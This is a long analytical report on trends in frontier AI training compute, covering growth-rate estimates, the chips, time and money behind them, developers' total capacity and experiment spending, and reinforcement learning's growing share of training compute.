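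Epoch AI may since have changed how it counts these programs. Its newer table puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the figure for GNMT, a Google translation system from the year before. At that size, AlphaGo Zero would not be an outlier. OpenAI estimated a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which, applied to Epoch AI's figure for AlexNet, implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, some 200 times the figure in the newer table. One possible explanation is that the newer figure leaves out the simulated games.

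The estimated growth rate depends more on the type of definition used for the frontier than on how many models it includes. For every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, growth since 2010 was between 5.2x and 5.4x a year. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues counted a model as large-scale if its compute was well above the average for a two-year window. Applying that rule to the 2024 data gives 3.7x a year instead of 5.3x, a difference that compounds to a factor of almost nine over six years.

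Before 2020, the largest AI systems included game-playing programs such as AlphaStar. Language models started far behind but were catching up, with their training compute growing at close to 10x a year. They reached the frontier at about the time of GPT-3, and from then on could grow only as fast as the frontier. The figure of 9.5x a year is therefore correct for language models as a group but a poor guide to growth since 2020.

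The growth rate of 5.0x per year after mid-2020 is uncertain. Sevilla and Roldán give a range of 3.1x to 7.3x, which they describe as a 90% interval in one place and an 80% interval in another. Over six years, the lower end would give a 900-fold increase and the upper end a 150,000-fold one. A fit with a jump in 2020 instead of a bend gives 6.7x per year, and its BIC is better by less than one point, so the two fit the data about equally well. Epoch AI's later range of 4x to 6x is narrower, but its two ends still differ by a factor of 11 over six years.

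Sevilla and Roldán suggest that growth in training compute slowed around 2018 because runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take time to build. Earlier deep learning experiments had been small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of them. Sevilla and Roldán say they are not confident in this explanation.

Growth at individual companies is harder to measure because each has released few large models. Training compute grew 5.3x a year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta, and the interval for OpenAI ran from 2.5x to 10.2x. The main GPT models alone give a rate of 10.9x a year, but there were only five of them. GPT-2 took about 100 times the compute of GPT-1, GPT-3 about 160 times that of GPT-2, and GPT-4 67 times that of GPT-3. Another 67-fold increase would have put GPT-5 at 1.4 × 10²⁷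 FLOP, but it probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

### Why 1,600-fold and 10,000-fold are both in use

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows training compute growing 5x a year for frontier language models. It also shows the trend among the top five rising about 10,000-fold since 2020. That is 4 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.2 from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

Part of the gap comes from the dates used. Growth of 5x a year gives a 3,800-fold increase between the releases of GPT-3 and Grok 4. Reaching 10,000-fold would take another seven months, and starting in January 2020 instead of late May accounts for five of them.

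The remaining difference, between 1,600 and 3,800, exists because GPT-3 was far above the line. At the end of February 2020, the five largest language models in Epoch AI's table were Google's Meena and T5-11B, Nvidia's Megatron-BERT, Facebook's XLM-RoBERTa and Microsoft's Turing-NLG. The geometric mean of their training compute (the average on a logarithmic scale) was 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-3, released three months later, used ten times as much.

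In September 2025 the top five models in the same table were Grok 4, Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth (which Meta was still training when Epoch AI made its estimate) and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Their geometric mean was 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about three times that. The mean had risen 5,100-fold, compared with 1,600-fold for the record. If the comparison starts the day after GPT-3's release, when GPT-3 was already in the top five, the mean rises only 2,800-fold.

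The dashboard's two figures are also inconsistent if the line extends to the dashboard's November 2026 date. Growing 5x a year for nearly seven years would give about a 60,000-fold increase, while a 10,000-fold increase over that period would mean growth of 3.8x a year. The 10,000-fold figure most likely describes a line ending in late 2025, because few later models have compute estimates.

The increase in training compute over GPT-3 itself is 1,600-fold. The 10,000-fold figure is the leading group's increase in training compute since the start of 2020, when a typical member used about a tenth as much as GPT-3.

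### Testing the trend on later models

Sevilla and Roldán checked their growth rates by starting from GPT-3 and calculating how large later record training runs should have been. The table repeats their results for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra and extends the calculation to three models released after their study. The value for GPT-6 Astra is the rough estimate based on OpenAI's figure of "more than 100,000 GPUs", and the brackets show the range under different assumptions.

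| Model | Release | Expected at 4x a year (FLOP) | Expected at 5x a year (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ (2.6 × 10²⁶ to 2.6 × 10²⁷) |

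The first two rows are weak evidence because GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra were in the data used to estimate the growth rates. Using only models from before GPT-3, Sevilla and Roldán found that training compute grew 3.2x a year for all notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. A 2020 forecast using these rates would have ranged from 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4 falls within that range, but the range is wide enough to include many other outcomes.

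Grok 3 and Grok 4 are a fairer test, and both fall between the two lines. Growth of 4.2x a year would give 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4.

Astra falls short of the trend of 4.2x a year, on which a record-setting model in September 2026 would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about three times the central estimate for Astra, which reaches that level only under the most generous assumptions about the run. The central estimate implies average growth of 3.5x a year since GPT-3, with a range of 2.9x to 4.2x. It is also only about 1.6 times the figure for Grok 4 from 14 months earlier, while the trend would have given a factor of five or six over that period. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, has guessed 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the models of 2026, which is also below the trend.

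The shortfall is smaller if the line starts from the typical leading model of February 2020 instead of GPT-3. Growth of 5x a year from there gives 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026, which Astra could well have reached. But that figure is for an average top-five model, and the largest run should be well above it.

Astra may not be the largest run of 2026. In September, Epoch AI's overview still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, though parts of that page were out of date. Most developers no longer publish enough to determine which run is largest. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the largest model with known training details is Llama 4 Behemoth, which used about a tenth of Grok 4's compute.

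EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but these summaries help very little in estimating training compute. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest category on the form. Llama 3.1 405B would fall in the same category, with about a twentieth of Astra's estimated compute. The summary does establish that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, so no previous training run needs to be added to its compute total.

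The missing information also makes it hard to check forecasts about the number of large models. Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Its two lists from 2025 contain four such models: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, the last labelled "speculative". Dozens more could exist, but no one outside the companies could confirm it.

Available hardware limits how large an undisclosed training run could be. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many such runs the largest site could complete in a month. Twenty would use 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate, the 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP expected with growth of 4x a year would take four and a half months, which is feasible. The 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP expected with growth of 5x a year would take 18 months. Data centres have grown since then,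 and a developer could combine several, but an undisclosed run of that size by September 2026 seems unlikely.

The best-documented candidate for a larger run is Grok 5. Willison (2026) quotes a May 2026 stock-market filing in which SpaceX, which now owns the Grok models, said it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre. The Epoch AI dashboard estimates the site's capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Assuming a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, the whole site could supply about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. However, SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic, and a third of the site would supply 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If Grok 5 came out at the end of 2026, average growth since GPT-3 would be 3.6x a year if it used a third of the site and 4.3x if it used all of it.

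## The chips, time and money behind the growth

Developers can increase the compute of a training run by using more chips or faster ones, running them for longer, or using more of their potential speed. All four have contributed since 2018, extra chips probably the most. The growth has therefore been expensive, and final training runs account for only a small part of what AI companies spend on compute.

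### Splitting growth into its factors

Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to the speed, number and running time of the chips used to train frontier models since 2018. As with total compute, it fitted straight lines to the logarithms, and it repeated the fits on 500 bootstrap samples of the models. The table gives the median growth rates with 80% intervals (10th to 90th percentile).

| Quantity | Growth per year | 80% interval | OOM per year | Share of growth |
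|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 0.15 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 0.23 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 0.18 | 33% |
| The three rates multiplied | 3.65x | | 0.56 | |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x | 0.62 | |

The shares come from logarithms because the factors multiply. Chip speed rose 41% a year, the number of chips 69% and the length of runs 53%. These rates add up to 163%, but multiply to give growth of 265%. Orders of magnitude do add up, so each factor's share is its annual increase in orders of magnitude divided by the sum of all three. For the number of chips, this is 0.228 ÷ (0.149 + 0.228 + 0.185), or 41%.

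Multiplying the three rates gives 3.65x a year, less than the 4.17x that Epoch AI measured directly. Over six years the gap would compound to a factor of 2.2. The gap arises because some data is missing. For example, a developer may publish the number of chips but not how long they ran, so the model is included in the trend for chip numbers but not in the trend for training time. Epoch AI therefore also multiplied the three quantities for each model with data on all three, and fitted a line to the results. This gave 4.27x a year, with no statistically significant difference from the direct measurement.

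The table omits utilisation because Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models. Among these, it grew by about 1.1x a year, which would account for 7% of the growth in compute, with a 90% interval from 0% to 12%. Utilisation has little room to grow because it cannot exceed 100%. At that rate, a utilisation of 30% in 2020 would reach 53% by 2026.

The results are similar for the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models, although the number of chips accounts for 48% of growth in the top 5. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed to 1.6x a year.

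In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. In the ten leading systems, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x a year. The total speed of the leading company-owned systems grew 3.0x a year, measured in the fastest number format each could use. Training runs also grew 1.4x longer each year. Multiplying the two rates gives 4.2x a year, the same rate that Sevilla and Roldán found for frontier models since 2018. But the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and draws partly on Epoch AI's own model database.

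### More chips and faster chips

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a machine for scientific research at a US government laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 newer Nvidia chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit. It had 7.2 times as many chips, so each chip must have been at least about seven times as fast.

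Chip counts alone are therefore a poor measure of a cluster's size, so the table converts them to H100-equivalents using peak speeds. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4.5, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. The figures for the Indiana site of Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

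| Cluster | Number of chips | Type | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2019 | 27,648 | Nvidia V100 | under 4,000 |
| GPT-4's training run | about 25,000 | Nvidia A100 | about 7,500 |
| GPT-4.5's training run | 40,000 to 100,000 | Nvidia H100 | 40,000 to 100,000 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | Nvidia H100 and H200 | 200,000 |
| Project Rainier in Indiana, end of 2025 | about 700,000 | Amazon Trainium2 | 470,000 |
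| GPT-6 Astra's training run | more than 100,000 | Nvidia GB200 (assumed) | more than 250,000 |

The Indiana site has 3.5 times as many chips as Colossus but only 2.4 times the computing power, because a Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100. A cluster's size also doesn't show how much of it a single run used. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required.

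Between GPT-4 and Astra, the number of chips rose fourfold and the speed of each about eightfold. Faster chips therefore accounted for about 60% of the growth in cluster power, more than twice their share in Epoch AI's analysis. Timing may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 on A100s shortly before the much faster H100 replaced them. Astra's chip count is also a minimum, so additional chips may have contributed more than this comparison suggests.

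Some of the increase in speed comes from using fewer bits per number. During the period that Pilz and colleagues studied, AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and partly to 8-bit numbers. Switching to 8 bits doubles the speed of an H100, which equals two years of growth at 1.41x a year, but a developer can make each switch only once.

Pilz and colleagues cite growth in 16-bit performance of 1.38x a year for AI chips in general, compared with 1.6x for those in the leading supercomputers. They think the difference arises because the owners of these supercomputers mostly buy the best chips available.

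### Longer runs

The length of training runs has grown 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x), doubling about every two years. Epoch AI fitted this trend to 38 language models that were among the five largest at release and had an estimated training time. The 1.53x figure in the breakdown above is based on the top ten models of all kinds since 2018.

Longer training is the simplest way to get more compute from an existing cluster, but it delays the release and keeps the chips from other work. Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomical, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods.

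Recent OpenAI models don't clearly follow the trend towards longer training runs. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to the leaked data, and Epoch AI estimates 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. The central estimate for Astra assumes 90 days. If run length had grown 1.4x a year from GPT-4's midpoint of 95 days, Astra's run would have lasted about ten months. In that time, its chips would have performed 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly above the 2.5 × 10²⁷ expected from growth of 4.2x a year. Astra's apparent shortfall in compute could therefore be due entirely to a short run, or to the 90-day assumption being wrong.

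### What a training run costs

The cost of a training run depends on whether it includes the full price of the hardware or only the share that the run uses up. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but the final training run cost only $40 million. The lower figure is an amortised cost, which spreads the purchase price over the hardware's useful life and adds electricity.

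Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses value as better chips come out, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude (28%) a year. The hardware part of the cost is then approximately

cost ≈ V × t × 0.14 × ln 10

where V is the value of the hardware when training starts and t is the length of the run in years. Suppose GPT-4's chips had been available for two years when training began. Hardware bought for $800 million would by then be worth about $420 million. Multiplying this by 95/365 of a year and by 0.32 (0.14 × ln 10) gives $35 million, which is close to the published figure once electricity is added.

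For models in the top ten by training compute, the amortised cost of training grew 2.4x a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at cloud rental rates, which made costs about twice as high but gave almost the same growth, 2.5x a year.

Epoch AI's 2026 dashboard puts growth in training costs at 3.5x a year, faster than the 2.4x estimated by Cottier and colleagues. Over six years, costs would rise about 1,800-fold at the higher rate and about 190-fold at the lower. The two figures probably cover different models and periods. Cottier and colleagues included game-playing and other systems from as early as 2016, while the dashboard lists its figure alongside the 5x-a-year growth in compute for frontier language models since 2020.

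Google's chips are another possible reason for the difference. Google doesn't sell its tensor processing units (TPUs), so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost. When models trained on TPUs are excluded, the researchers' estimate of the growth rate rises to 3.0x a year, with an interval of 2.4x to 3.7x that includes the dashboard's figure.

Costs grow more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more computation over time. Dividing the dashboard's 5x growth in compute by its 3.5x growth in cost gives an improvement of 1.43x a year. This is close to the dashboard's figure for chips, whose performance per dollar has risen 1.49x a year since 2023, after inflation. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the GB200.

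Hardware prices for whole supercomputers have risen 1.9x a year, more slowly than the 2.4x a year that Cottier and colleagues found for the cost of training. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to longer training runs and rising staff costs. Longer runs are enough to explain it, since 1.9x multiplied by the 1.4x annual growth in run length is already 2.7x. Citing staff costs seems to be a mistake, because the 2.4x figure covers only hardware and electricity.

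Staff are a large part of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff, including their equity, made up 29–49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, while electricity made up only 2–6%. These costs cover experiments as well as the final training run. On the same basis, the hardware cost rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4.

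Astra may have been cheaper than either cost trend suggests. Renting its 100,000 chips would have cost between $540 million and about $1 billion, based on the durations and prices that Infobae quotes. If GPT-4's run cost about $80 million at rental rates, twice its amortised cost, then the cost rose 7- to 13-fold in three and a half years, or 1.7x to 2.1x a year.

### From one run to a whole company

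AI companies' total computing capacity has grown about as fast as the compute used in their largest training runs. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over several years, measured by electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), its capacity grew about 17-fold over those two years, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is an average of 4.1x a year, almost the same as the long-run growth in frontier training compute.

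OpenAI's power rose only about 9.5-fold over the same period. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from chips that do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimated this factor by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. A megawatt of computing equipment can run about 690 H100s, or 480 GB200s that do the work of 1,200 H100s.

Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, that spending implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, within 6% of the estimate from power. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

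Capacity at the other leading developers is less certain, especially at Google DeepMind and Meta, because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI development and the rest of their business.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
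| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Compute spending grew quickly again in 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year, roughly three times its 2025 total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The same analysis puts OpenAI's growth at 3x per year.

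These companies can spend so much partly because they rent most of their computers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. At that price, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would have cost about $72 billion to build, more than four times what it spent on cloud computing in 2025. Even so, OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

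OpenAI also expects to spend much more in future. In February 2026 it told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute. A presentation five months later raised that figure by more than 40%, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Both figures are plans, so they are weak evidence of how much compute OpenAI will use.

### How much goes to experiments

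Most of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to research and development (R&D), but only a small part of that paid for the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs at about $500 million, or 9.6% of the R&D total. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

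The $5 billion figure rests partly on an assumption. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the research figure. The reports were based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they also included a forecast for the last quarter.

GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive of the final training runs. Even under Epoch AI's highest assumptions, with 100,000 H100s running for 165 days at $3 an hour each, it would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the estimated R&D spending.

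Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the stock exchange. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Only MiniMax's share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. That share would be about 12% without an uncertain estimate for one family of video models.

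These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation are probably less lopsided. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's other R&D work had half the utilisation of its final runs, final runs would account for about 18% of the operations instead of 10%.

Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much smaller role for experiments, with total development taking only 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. Their range covered developing a single model and relied mainly on evidence from the early language models GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM. OpenAI's $5 billion covers all of its research, including work that may only benefit later models. Experiments may also have become more important since GPT-3, but comparing the two estimates can't establish that because they measure different things.

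Anthropic still uses most of its compute for R&D, according to the accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before a planned sale of shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The article estimates that at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The filing doesn't separate final training runs from the rest.

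Counting only final training runs can miss most of the growth in a developer's compute. GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

At 40% utilisation, half of OpenAI's end-2025 capacity could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, 14 times the central estimate for Astra's training run. Experiments would probably achieve lower utilisation, but even at 20% the total would be seven times that estimate. Some of this compute goes into finding better training methods, which can raise effective compute.

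## Reinforcement learning's growing share of training compute

Since late 2024, developers have used a growing share of training compute for reinforcement learning (RL). Until then, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, including RL. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, gave developers a reason to use much more compute for RL. By July 2025, xAI was suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

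### Where the operations go

An RL run repeatedly generates attempts at problems, scores them and updates the model. SemiAnalysis describes how this works in GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The update then makes the correct attempts, now at +0.75, more probable and the wrong ones, at −0.25, less probable.

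RL takes eight or ten operations per parameter for each token the model writes and learns from, compared with six for each token of pretraining text. The update takes the same six, and writing the token adds two for a forward pass. Some versions also run a frozen copy of the original model over each attempt to check how far the new model has moved from it, and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts another two operations for this.

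In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 48 maths problems at a time. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, with up to 14,336 tokens per attempt, so one batch could contain 11 million tokens. Generating that many tokens takes 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and training on them takes 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The update accounts for three-quarters of these operations but may take less than half of the chip time. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch its weights from memory for each one, so they are idle for much of the writing. If the chips reached 35% utilisation during updates and 10% during writing, writing would take 54% of the chip time.

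The compute needed for scoring varies most. Comparing a number with the answer key takes almost none, but a second neural network that reads and grades each attempt needs its own forward pass. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training, according to Axios. This supervision could add either a lot of compute to the run or very little.

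Two RL runs can use the same total compute in quite different ways. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) compares four uses of a fixed compute budget: a larger model, longer training, more attempts or better feedback. A larger model uses more compute per token, which leaves less for attempts and updates. Wilhelm recommends that researchers publish how the compute was divided as well as the total.

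### Why RL compute is harder to count

An outsider can estimate pretraining compute from just the number of parameters and tokens. For RL, the token count depends on how many attempts the model made and how long they were, and both can change during the run. Some attempts also use compute without changing the weights. This happens when all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, because each attempt's score then equals the average. Khatri and colleagues left such problems out of the update, but only after the model had generated the attempts.

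Estimates from hardware must account for RL's lower utilisation, which Epoch AI assumes to be 5–20%, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. An hour of RL on a given chip thus performs about half as many operations as an hour of pretraining, so RL's share of a run looks about twice as large in chip-hours as it does in FLOP.

Part of the waste comes from coordinating chips that work at different speeds. Developers usually have some chips generate attempts while others update the model. Making each group wait for the other wastes too much compute to be practical at scale, according to SemiAnalysis. Most open-source systems instead let the first group keep generating attempts with slightly outdated weights. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they allowed a lag of up to eight updates.

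### From 1% to parity

The clearest published figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an openly downloadable model from January 2025 that learned to reason through RL alone. Khatri and colleagues put its RL at 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. That implies 2.67 million chip-hours of pretraining, so the percentage appears to compare chip-hours rather than operations. Epoch AI's ranges for utilisation imply that the RL took between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.1 × 10²² FLOP, which is 6–23% of GPT-3's training compute but 0.5–5% of the operations in R1-Zero's pretraining.

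OpenAI has said that o3 used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1, but has not given either amount. As an illustration, Toby Ord supposes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that RL compute rose from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute.

The evidence for RL's share of Grok 4's training compute is a chart that xAI showed at the model's launch, in which the bars for pretraining and RL are about the same size. If Grok 4's pretraining took as much compute as Grok 3's estimated total of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an equal amount of RL compute would bring Grok 4's total to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates only 5 × 10²⁶. The two totals would agree if the chart compares chip-hours and RL ran at about half the utilisation of pretraining, but both are too rough to establish this.

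Comparable figures for 2026 are scarce. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's marketing blog, reports second-hand that the software company Cursor used more compute on RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. Cursor had scaled up RL 20-fold from the previous version on the same base, so RL for that version must have used more than 5% as much compute as pretraining.

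| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model before September 2024 | about 1% (all post-training) | Epoch AI's estimate |
| o1, September 2024 | about 1% | Ord's illustration |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.75% | Chip-hours |
| o3, April 2025 | about 10% | Ord's illustration |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about 100% | xAI's launch chart |
| Composer 1.5, by May 2026 | over 100% | Company statement, reported second-hand |

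RL compute can match pretraining compute much more easily when the base model is small. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, or between 4.5 × 10²² and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP at 5–20% utilisation. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so an RL run of this size would add 6–25%. The same run would add less than 0.5% to the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

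### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI's newer estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fits the hardware evidence better than its older one, 6.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI says it knows more about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations. At the low end of its estimates, 40,000 H100s running for 90 days could have performed 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed, so the older figure would require a utilisation of only 21%. The middle of its ranges for chips and days, at 35% utilisation, gives 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the newer figure.

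The evidence on GPT-5's training compute is only indirect. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-5 was among them, it used less than a third as much compute as GPT-4.5. SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on the pretrained GPT-4o model. If so, OpenAI didn't need a new pretraining run for GPT-5, although GPT-4o's pretraining would still count towards GPT-5's total compute.

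In a simplified example from Epoch AI, OpenAI spends $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the methods behind reasoning models, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI bases the tenfold saving in pretraining on limited data and says it varies between benchmarks. The example also understates the cost of the real GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI expects was slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million.

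OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got a better model still, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute. Post-training takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial is slower and more expensive with a larger model. It also requires suitable problems, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

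It would have been hard for OpenAI to free up enough chips for a much larger pretraining run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. He said that tying up so many for three months "would be pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needed chips for its users and its experiments.

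The best models no longer came from the largest training runs because improving a model through post-training had come to take far less additional compute than improving it through pretraining. When post-training is 1% of a run's compute, tripling it raises the total by 2%, while tripling pretraining nearly triples the total. Epoch AI estimated that the two increases would improve a model about equally. Developers therefore put their limited compute into post-training, often on models of moderate size. Some still built very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these didn't clearly beat smaller rivals.

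In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon require a substantial amount of compute. GPT-6 Astra almost certainly did use more. Its central estimate, 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about four times the figure for GPT-4.5, and its lowest estimate is slightly above that figure. OpenAI also called the run its largest ever. It is unclear whether post-training caused the increase, because OpenAI attributes Astra to large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment without saying how much went to each.

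### How reward grows with RL compute

For pretraining, developers have had scaling laws since 2020. RL had nothing comparable until Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They fitted the share of problems a model solves, R, to the compute spent on RL, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the researchers' preferred method. The table shows the formula's results for that value.

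| RL compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the eventual gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1x | 1% |
| 0.33x | 10% |
| 1x | 50% |
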